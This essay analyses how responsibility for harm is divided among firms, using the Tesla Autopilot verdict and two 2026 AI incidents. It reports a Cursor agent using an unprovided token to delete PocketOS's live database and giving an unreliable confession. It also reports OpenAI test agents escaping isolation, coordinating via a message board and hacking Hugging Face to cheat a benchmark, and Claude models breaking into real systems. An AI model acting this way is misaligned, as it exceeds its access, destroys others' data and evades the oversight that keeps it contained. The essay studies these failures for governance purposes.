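In August 2025, the jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) that Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies total compensation of about $130 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

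The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page still listed the appeal as pending in August.

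Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishment has no basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a percentage of fault only compares the two parties. A company can bear the smaller share and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, particularly if the other party was reckless. The appeal also raises the separate question of whether Tesla's conduct met Florida's standard for punitive damages.

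### Percentages and future tasks

The jury's decision to give McGee 67 per cent of the responsibility for the crash is plausible, but it is no guide to dividing the work of preventing the next one. McGee can put his phone away, but he cannot change the software in other people's cars. Tesla can update the software in all of them at once, whatever share of responsibility the jury gave it. A limit on which roads Autopilot can be used on also cannot be divided in proportion to fault, because a partial limit would still allow its use on unsuitable roads.

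The judgment did not order Tesla to add any of the missing features, and other carmakers cannot tell from the sum awarded which of the three they need. They can learn even less from settlements. Tesla has since settled several cases, including one over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine in California. The terms are confidential, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

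A verdict can still influence design, because a company that expects to pay for crashes has a financial reason to prevent them. The strength of that reason depends on how the law divides the loss.

### Why a fixed share can be too small

The refund agent makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose double refunds cost the shop €40,000 in an average year. The integrator could prevent all of them with a duplicate check costing €15,000 a year, and the payment service already recognises the reference numbers that the check needs. Having the shop's staff approve every repeated refund would cost €30,000. (All these figures are invented.)

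Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the party that could avoid it most cheaply. This party, now known as the cheapest cost avoider, is the integrator here. Calabresi's principle is a version of the capacity rule that takes the cost of prevention into account, and it does not depend on who was to blame. For cases in which nobody knows the cheapest precaution, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later proposed placing liability on the party best able to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result.

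Now suppose the law always makes the integrator pay 33 per cent of the loss, the share that the jury gave Tesla, and leaves the rest with the shop. The check would save the integrator only €13,200, less than its €15,000 cost, so the integrator does not build it. Together the two firms lose €40,000 a year that the check would have prevented. The integrator will build the check only if its share is above 37.5 per cent (€15,000 divided by €40,000). More generally, a firm that pays a fixed share of a loss has no financial reason to take a precaution that costs more than its share of the saving, even if the precaution is worth far more to everyone together.

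Dividing the loss differently only moves the problem to another party. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When people produce something jointly and their shares of the proceeds always add up to exactly the total, no division can give every member the full benefit of her own effort. The same applies to losses. To give both the shop and the integrator a full incentive through fixed payments, each would have to bear €40,000 when the refunds go wrong. Together they would pay €80,000 for a €40,000 loss, and the surplus would have to go to somebody else.

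The two firms could avoid this waste by bargaining. If the shop paid €5,000 towards the check, the integrator would spend €10,000 to save €13,200, and the shop would spend €5,000 to save €26,800. But the shop would have to know that the check is possible and what it would prevent. The people standing beside the road in Key Largo had no chance to negotiate with Tesla.

### Strict liability and negligence

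One alternative is to make the integrator strictly liable for the whole loss, whether or not it is at fault. It then builds the check, because spending €15,000 saves it €40,000. But the shop has no reason to be careful if the integrator always reimburses it. Suppose the agent also makes €6,000 a year of other mistaken refunds, which the shop could prevent by spending €1,000 on sensible limits. The shop will not spend the €1,000 if it expects full compensation.

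The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take the care the law requires, so the integrator builds the check to escape liability. The shop then bears any remaining losses, so it sets the limits as well.

| Rule | Integrator's gain from the €15,000 check | Does it build the check? | Shop's gain from the €1,000 limits | Does it set them? |
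|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares, 33% integrator and 67% shop | €13,200 | No | €4,020 | Yes |
| Strict liability of the integrator for everything | €40,000 | Yes | €0 | No |
| Negligence, with both duties settled | €40,000 | Yes | €6,000 | Yes |

Strict liability can achieve the same result if a careless shop loses its right to compensation, though a court must then decide what the shop should have done. A drawback of negligence, which Shavell also identified, is that a careful integrator pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to sell fewer agents in markets where they are risky even with every sensible precaution.

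Negligence gives firms a reason to take care even if courts divide the loss between firms that are both at fault. As William Landes and Richard Posner explained in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980), a careless party bears the whole loss if every other party has taken due care. Each firm that expects the others to be careful therefore compares the cost of its own precaution with the full €40,000 loss. The integrator cannot safely count on the shop being careless, because the shop can avoid its own share by spending €1,000.

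This reasoning depends on the law having settled whose job the check was. Landes and Posner distinguished accidents that several parties should each take care to prevent from those in which only one of them needs to act. The duplicate check is a case of the second kind, because two checks would be little better than one. If no court has decided who must build it, the integrator can argue that a reasonable firm would have left it to the payment service, and the payment service can argue the reverse. This uncertainty affects the integrator much as a small fixed share of the loss would. If it sees a 30 per cent chance of a court holding it responsible for the whole loss, it expects to pay €12,000 and again does not build the check.

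The Key Largo case also departs from the ideal because the other party was careless. Distracted drivers are common, and the threat of liability will not make all of them attentive. A carmaker that expects to share the loss with such drivers has a weaker incentive to prevent crashes than one that would bear it alone. If Tesla expected to pay a third of the compensation in every similar case, it would save money by adopting a safeguard only if the safeguard cost less than a third of the harm it prevented.

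The punitive damages more than make up for that in this one case, since the $243 million award against Tesla is almost twice the total loss. Even under the limit the three attorneys general propose, Tesla would pay about $172 million, still more than the total loss. But such awards are hard to predict and come years after the design decision, and this one may not survive the appeal. A federal rule on where Level 2 systems may operate would have made it clear to Tesla in 2017 that the job was its own, before anyone had to estimate what a jury might do.

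## The PocketOS database deletion, 2026

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software car-rental businesses use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Four separate companies each controlled something that could have prevented the deletion, whereas Tesla could have restricted Autopilot on its own.

### Nine seconds and two days

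The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X on 25 April. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool made by the company Anysphere, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The previous day, a Friday, the agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. In Crane's telling, the deletion happened like this:

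1. The agent met a credential that did not match, which blocked its task.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. Railway's system accepted the token and asked for no confirmation.
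5. The backups that Railway kept with the volume disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of bookings made in the previous three months. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

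Railway restored the database on Sunday, 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). The recovery was apparently complete (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Press reports describe a 30-hour outage, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that PocketOS had to work from the old backup for two days.

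### What each company could have done

| Company | Role | What it knew or had already done | What it could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | Its staff had seen the model use access tokens it came across | Training the model to ask before using a token that nobody gave it |
| Anysphere | Integrator | It advertised guardrails against destructive commands | Human approval before any command that deletes stored data |
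| PocketOS | Deployer | It had written safety rules for the agent | Keeping the token where the agent could not read it, and a recent backup at another company |
| Railway | Infrastructure provider | Its dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours | The same delay for requests from other programs, and tokens that cannot delete data |

Railway had already built one of the missing safeguards. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, written by Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab before the incident, explained that anyone who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. They also had to be an administrator and, if the account used two-factor authentication, pass that check. Abdelwahab blamed accidental deletions on the tools, not on people's lack of skill. But Railway's API, the interface that other programs use, still carried out deletions immediately.

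Anthropic knew that the model sometimes used tokens it had not been given. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports on the model's testing, describes an employee asking the model to submit code to the website GitHub without having logged it in. The model searched for a token, found one despite evidence that it belonged to another user, and used it. In another case, it used a token it had found to post a message from an employee's account on the chat service Slack. Anthropic also ran more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes, and an older Claude model graded Opus 4.6 as more cautious about destructive actions than its predecessor. A model can be more cautious on average and still occasionally use a token it finds to run a destructive command.

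Anthropic's warning was public, but it was in a document of more than a hundred pages that a small software company is unlikely to read. Anysphere was better placed to act on the warning because it chose which commands its product would run without approval.

Crane examined PocketOS's own part least. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", Information Age reported. He didn't intend to give it access, but an agent has access to any token stored in a file it can read. Crane says he would never have stored the token there if he had known it could delete volumes. That is a fairly good excuse for storing the token there, but it doesn't excuse the lack of recent backups, because a business that holds live reservations needs a copy less than three months old.

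### Crane's account and Railway's reply

Crane blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds protections, and he did not want readers to see the deletion as "one bad agent or one bad API". He considered Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's because they affected every Railway customer with live data. He left Anthropic's responsibility for a later article and ended with five demands. Railway's answers below come from Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published four days after the deletion.

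| Crane's demand | Railway's answer |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself | A 48-hour delay on all deletions, including those through the API |
| Tokens limited by operation, environment and resource | Narrower tokens already existed, and Railway would make the choice clearer |
| Backups stored apart from the data | Separate off-site backups already existed, and Railway would now delay deleting the customer's own backups |
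| Published recovery times | No commitment |
| Protections outside the model's written instructions | The delay, and a dedicated connection that gives agents a fixed set of tools |

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full control. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious.

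Crane was therefore wrong that no limits existed. But the limits Abdelwahab lists for these tokens restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. He mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that a user logs into through Railway. Web domains usually belong to the live service, so a token limited to PocketOS's live environment might still have been able to delete the live database. A token limited to staging would have protected the database but would probably have been useless for the job PocketOS needed it for.

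Crane relied on Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deleted all its backups, and reasonably but mistakenly concluded that the data was gone. Abdelwahab explained that Railway also kept "disaster backups" elsewhere in case of events such as hardware failure, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

Some of Railway's other remedies had little to do with the failure. Its new Guardrails feature let administrators switch off two actions, both related to public network access rather than deletion. Abdelwahab also recommended Railway's own agent, which he said held every destructive operation for the user to review. In June, a customer posting as murphycrews complained in *Incident Report* that this agent had overwritten working credentials and deployed the change without asking. This is only one user's complaint, but a review step should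 catch that kind of action.

Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Anysphere or Anthropic by the time Railway announced its changes, so there was no public explanation of why Cursor's guardrails had not stopped the command.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent generated a first-person reply that listed the safety rules it had broken and concluded that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this reply as a written admission, and many headlines drew on it.

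The agent's apology is weak evidence about the cause. A language model composes such an answer from the conversation so far, which by then included the commands, their result and a question from the user who had lost the data. The answer can describe the commands accurately because they are in the conversation. The statement that the agent "guessed" is less reliable, because the model has no dependable record of what led it to act and may produce a plausible reason instead. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, and Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* makes a similar point. Such a model would be expected to apologize and accept all the blame whatever had gone wrong.

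The confession also applies at least one rule too broadly. The rule it quotes bans destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them, but git is a program for tracking versions of code, and a request to Railway is not a git command. To repair Cursor, an engineer would need to know whether the agent had ignored a rule against deleting volumes or had never received one, and the confession doesn't make that clear. The full session log and Cursor's settings would be much better evidence. Crane published the delete command and the confession, but not the log.

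### What the contracts left to PocketOS

Anysphere's *Terms of Service* let users switch on a feature that runs the agent's code without review. Users who do so accept all the risks, expressly including data loss, and are solely responsible for safeguards, testing and monitoring. Crane did not say whether PocketOS had switched it on. Whether or not the feature is on, the terms make users bear all the risks of using the agent's suggestions. Anysphere added this wording in June 2025, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025). The terms cap Anysphere's total liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a customer paying a hypothetical $40 a month could claim at most $240. Companies with a separately negotiated agreement may have better terms.

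Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* exclude compensation for lost data, cap liability at 12 months' fees and leave the customer to judge where human review is appropriate. If PocketOS used Claude through a Cursor subscription, Anthropic's customer was Anysphere, and PocketOS had no contract with Anthropic covering that use.

Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) requires customers to make their own backups and not to keep their data only on Railway. It also makes them responsible for every use of the service that results from their access. PocketOS may instead have been on the standard terms. According to the summary of Railway's *Terms of Service*, those terms also cap damages and cover the customer's responsibility for the security of its credentials.

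Together, terms like these make the customer responsible for nearly every precaution. This is sensible for backups, because any customer can store a copy elsewhere. If the enterprise agreement applied, PocketOS neglected its assigned task of keeping a recent backup. Making the customer responsible for monitoring is harder to justify, for the same reason as making the shop inspect every refund. Making the customer limit what a token can do is even harder to justify, because a customer can only choose among the types that Railway offers. This does not meet Persson and Hedlund's requirement that responsibility come with matching influence. Such a division of responsibility passes the test of completeness but fails the tests of fairness and effectiveness.

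A cap of a few hundred dollars gives a company even less financial reason to prevent a large loss than a one-third share like Tesla's would. Bad publicity seems to have mattered more. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within days, and Railway changed its API the same week.

Customers without a large audience may fare worse. In August 2026, a Cursor user posting as K.J.H_K reported in *Critical Windows Data-Loss Incident* (2026) that the agent had deleted most of a separate drive during unrelated work. The user said that Anysphere's response relied partly on its limits on liability and came before the technical findings the user had requested. In public, an Anysphere representative only invited the user to write to an email address.

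The rental businesses were in the weakest position, because they had probably never agreed to anything with Anthropic, Anysphere or Railway and could look only to PocketOS. (European Union product liability rules would not have helped with the data itself, since they exclude data used for professional purposes.)

### An incident nobody investigated

No independent body investigated the deletion, so the public record consists mainly of two accounts. One is by a customer harmed by the deletion, who had already contacted lawyers, and the other is by a supplier, whose post also promoted its products.

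Other records add less than they seem to. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page links the case to three reports. One of them, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), mostly retells Crane's post. The database also lists Cursor as the developer, which leaves Anthropic's role unclear. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a monitor run by the OECD, is AI-generated. It names real estate as an affected industry and does not mention that Railway recovered the data. Leib's report mistakenly calls Cursor a Railway product.

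Crane's account has its own inconsistencies. He quotes a reply Cooper sent soon after the deletion, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible", but complains later in the post that Cooper has not responded publicly. After the recovery, he praised Cooper for stepping in as soon as he found out. Such inconsistencies are normal in an angry post written during an emergency, and an investigator would have resolved them by comparing messages and times.

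The most reliable statements are those that each side made against its own interest. Railway acknowledged that its API offered no way to undo a deletion, and Crane acknowledged that he had stored the token. Other questions remain open because nobody with authority asked them, including whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands without approval, whether Cursor's guardrails examined the request, and why Railway could not say for more than 30 hours whether it had the data, when it could restore it in 30 minutes. Answering the last question might have revealed another unassigned task, such as telling support staff that the off-site backups existed.

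The NTSB's recommendations after Tempe went beyond Uber to regulators and, through an association, to other states. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway fixed its own service, but nobody had the job of asking other hosting companies whether their APIs also deleted data immediately.

### Replit's and Amazon's explanations

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent called this a catastrophic failure, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did, which is another reason to distrust an agent's account of its own mistakes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, attributed the deletion to the product. He called it unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and began separating test databases from live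 ones automatically.

Amazon gave a different explanation for an outage in December 2025, when a cost-reporting service of its cloud business went down for 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error by one of its own engineers, specifically badly configured access permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

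Each company's explanation suits its interests. Replit sells to people who may not know how to code, so it could hardly blame a customer for misconfiguring a database. Amazon sells Kiro to professional engineers and had a reason to protect the tool's reputation. Railway, which had built neither the agent nor the model, attributed the deletion to its old API, the broad token and the agent's misinterpretation of its task.

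The companies' repairs were more alike than their explanations. Replit separated databases, Amazon required a second engineer to review access to live systems, and Railway delayed deletions. These measures limit the damage from an agent's mistakes without relying on the model to behave better. Replit and Amazon could act without negotiating with anyone because each ran both the agent and the systems it acted on.

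### Whose job it was to limit the token

A token that could only change domains would have stopped this deletion, even with the same model, agent and careless storage. According to Crane, Railway's customers had been asking for more limited tokens for years, so Railway cannot easily claim it had not thought of them.

Capacity singles out Railway, because only Railway can change what its tokens permit, whether for one customer or for all of them. As in the refund case, causal contribution does not point to just one company.

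Dependence also makes Railway responsible to PocketOS, which could not inspect or alter Railway's permission system. But the rental businesses depended on PocketOS, so PocketOS had a duty to them to choose the narrowest token available and keep it away from the agent, even if Railway should have offered a better one.

The role rule is less clear. Railway's enterprise agreement commits it to "commercially reasonable" safeguards against accidental or unauthorised changes to customers' data, but also makes customers responsible for how others use their access, so each side could cite it against the other. Benefit does not settle the question either, because all four companies gained from the agent's work. It does support asking Railway to pay for the change, since Railway was promoting a way to connect agents to its service the day before the deletion.

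On Collins's view, these four companies, like the firms behind the refund agent, had no duty as a group. That matters less here, because Railway is a collective in her sense and can build the token alone, so it can hold the duty without any duties to coordinate. Coordination would matter for a different safeguard, in which Cursor recognised Railway's tokens and asked the user before using one. Railway would have to give its tokens a recognisable form and Anysphere would have to make Cursor check for it, so each would have a reason to approach the other.

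Railway took on only part of the task. It extended the 48-hour delay within days and promised to make the existing choice of tokens clearer, but Abdelwahab's post included no announcement of a token limited to particular operations. A customer could now reverse a deletion if somebody noticed in time, but a token created to manage domains might still authorize one.

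## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI controlled nearly everything that failed, but its teams had a gap between them similar to the one in the PocketOS deletion, where none of the four companies involved could see the whole chain.

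OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents got out of that environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

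OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model.

OpenAI was the developer, integrator and deployer, and also ran the servers used for the tests. Its management therefore had authority over every safeguard inside the test environment.

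### The warning signs

OpenAI's technical report describes three warnings before the attack and one after it.

| Date | What staff saw | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team that the report does not name | No response described |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using the board | Security responders | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
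| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of the server, which had just failed | Incident responders | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and reported a flaw to its maker; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Security responders | Stopped the test and, the next day, connected it with the Hugging Face attack |

Each of the first three groups had part of the explanation. The team in May knew that agents were communicating and getting online. The responders in June knew about the message board. The responders in July knew that agents could take over a shared server, and they repaired it. Together, these facts were a strong reason to keep the tests suspended.

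According to OpenAI, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 July, although responders had found the board eight days earlier. Information therefore failed to pass upwards within incident response, as well as across from another team.

### Why nobody put the signs together

Part of the reason is that OpenAI treated the July outage as a security incident. Its security team did the usual work of closing the hole, removing stolen credentials and restoring the service. Whether the agents' cooperation was itself dangerous was a question about alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw even the attack on Hugging Face primarily as a security issue. CyberScoop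 reported that by late August OpenAI had concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

Who handled the problem therefore depended on its category. Alignment researchers might have recognised the board's importance, but they were not responsible for handling the outage, and the security team had little reason to think that a repaired server still posed an alignment problem.

Deciding on 27 June whether the test should continue was part of somebody's job, and the on-call staff gave advice that turned out badly. Nobody was assigned the separate safety task of collecting every report, from any team, of agents exceeding their limits and deciding whether testing could safely continue. Several people at OpenAI could have done this, since the company already had the necessary knowledge.

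A New York Times article, quoted in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, complicates this explanation. According to the article, two employees had told senior executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly to keep releases on schedule. The employees were anonymous, and their warning came months before the attack and concerned monitoring in general. But if they were right, people with the authority to assign the work had heard about part of the problem and declined to assign it.

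OpenAI's report does not explain why the team in May failed to alert the security leaders, or who made the final decision to continue on 27 June. Thompson criticised the report on the 11 September attacks for the same kind of omission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, makes a related complaint that OpenAI's report contains no reasoning by its employees. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether the May team lacked a reporting channel, had one and ignored it, or reported to someone who did nothing, and each of these failures would need a different fix.

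### Contributions from outside OpenAI

Other organisations also contributed, including JFrog, which made the software on the server that the agents misused. OpenAI hosted and configured its own copy. JFrog was the obvious one to repair flaws in its product, but these flaws had been unknown, so it had nothing specific to fix until somebody reported them. OpenAI had given many separate test runs the same server login. It could have changed that without JFrog, and did so after the outage.

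The agents also used login credentials that other people had left in public. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Their owners could have cancelled them. Hugging Face was better placed to search its platform for exposed credentials and cancel them for everyone, though it could not have caught those posted elsewhere. OpenAI later said the models had accessed credentials for four accounts on four other services. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that in some of those cases "the front door was left open", according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

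Weak account security is a good reason to ask account holders to be more careful, but they had no way of knowing that OpenAI's test might reach them. Under the dependence rule, OpenAI had the stronger duty because only it could contain its agents.

The test itself also contributed to the incident, though less obviously. METR reports ExploitGym's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Somebody should have removed the impossible tasks or given agents an accepted way to stop. The test's developers could have done this for every user, while OpenAI could have used its own results to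 identify suspicious tasks before running them again.

OpenAI and Hugging Face also each knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's server. Once the companies compared their evidence, they connected the break-in to OpenAI's models within a day, much as the refund firms could have found their fault by comparing payment records.

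### Who owns the tasks in OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's technical report ends with a plan of action. The table gives its main tasks and the owners it identifies.

| Task | Owner in the plan |
|---|---|
| Restrict connections from research systems and isolate risky model code | No team named |
| Look for weaknesses in the research environment | Existing security and red-team processes, followed by more automated testing |
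| Monitor the models' written reasoning during training and tests | No team named |
| Respond to the most severe alerts from this monitoring | Safety, security and research teams |
| Build a tool that can halt tests across the company | No team named |
| Train models not to cheat or exceed their access, and set thresholds for intervening | No team named |
| Define which behaviour staff must escalate | No team named; rules still in development |
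| Specify which teams must join a response | OpenAI, at a later date |
| Specify who may pause work, contact affected outsiders and approve a restart | OpenAI, at a later date |
| Oversee safeguards and safety practices | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

OpenAI may have privately assigned some of these jobs, and a public report need not say which teams have them. But the plan explicitly postpones deciding who can stop a test and who can restart it, the decisions that mattered most on 27 June and 7 July. This fits Thompson's argument that an inquiry that doesn't trace past decisions tends to leave no one responsible for future ones.

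OpenAI also decided to centralise incident response, so that security, safety and alignment concerns go through one process. This change addresses the unassigned task most directly, because one process could receive the kinds of reports that went to different teams between May and July. The plan does not specify who will lead the process or whether that person could overrule a research team with a deadline.

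OpenAI has a more definite rule for severe alerts. It expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Responders let the test run on 27 June because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a good reason to let it continue. Giving the duty to three teams could recreate Miller's bystander problem, with each team waiting for another to act. As a partial solution, OpenAI is working on a system that automatically ends a test when nobody responds in time.

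OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after learning exactly what to look for. OpenAI had also detected relevant activity three times already, and an earlier alert would have helped only if the person receiving it had stopped the test.

OpenAI was reorganising its safety work at the same time. By mid-August it had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the team's duties to other groups, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Such a change can put safety work closer to the people building models. But unless somebody checks that every old duty has been reassigned, some can be dropped, as happened when Uber merged two jobs in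 its test cars.

### An outside review with a narrow scope

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in depth with nine of its researchers and analysed about 1,300 records of agent runs. Their report describes the agents' behaviour in far more detail than OpenAI's does.

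The investigation has almost no findings about OpenAI as an organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) states that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. METR adds that OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warning. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which covers nearly all the records the researchers saw. The warnings of 27 June and 5 July fell within the dates OpenAI set, but an agent's records cannot show why a person on call let a test continue.

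The researchers disclosed other limits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that any important removals are noted in it. The researchers had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR warns that it may have missed errors in the model's analysis.

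Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for letting in outside investigators but object that it chose them and decided what they saw. The comparison with Tempe supports their objection, because Uber took part in the NTSB's investigation but the Board set the scope and examined how the company was run. No comparable body had the job of investigating OpenAI. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

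Public authorities may learn more. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). But the attorneys general are mainly looking for violations of the law, and an organisation can leave a safety task unassigned without breaking the law. European rules may not cover the unreleased model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

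At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling information and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He answered, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. In a joint letter, the three said current employees had become afraid to speak up. If so, the dismissals could harm the new response process, which depends on employees reporting what they see.

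### Model behaviour and Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI attributes much of the incident to the models' behaviour. Its technical report describes misaligned behaviour in a rare combination of circumstances: impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. This is probably accurate, but people at OpenAI had shaped each of those circumstances. They had chosen the test, trained the research model to be persistent and allowed some agents to work for unusually long periods. During training, OpenAI's scoring had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

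In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Whoever chose the lighter settings for the July test therefore had a large effect on the risk. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to use them, to measure what the models could do, but they made containment and monitoring more important. The report attributes the configuration to OpenAI as a whole and names no team that had to confirm the isolation worked before a test began.

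Anthropic faced similar questions about its own tests. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

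The agents in OpenAI's test had to defeat the isolation, but in Anthropic's test the connection to the internet was already open. The unassigned or neglected task is therefore easier to describe in Anthropic's case. Somebody should have checked before each test that the environment was closed, which does not require predicting what a model will do.

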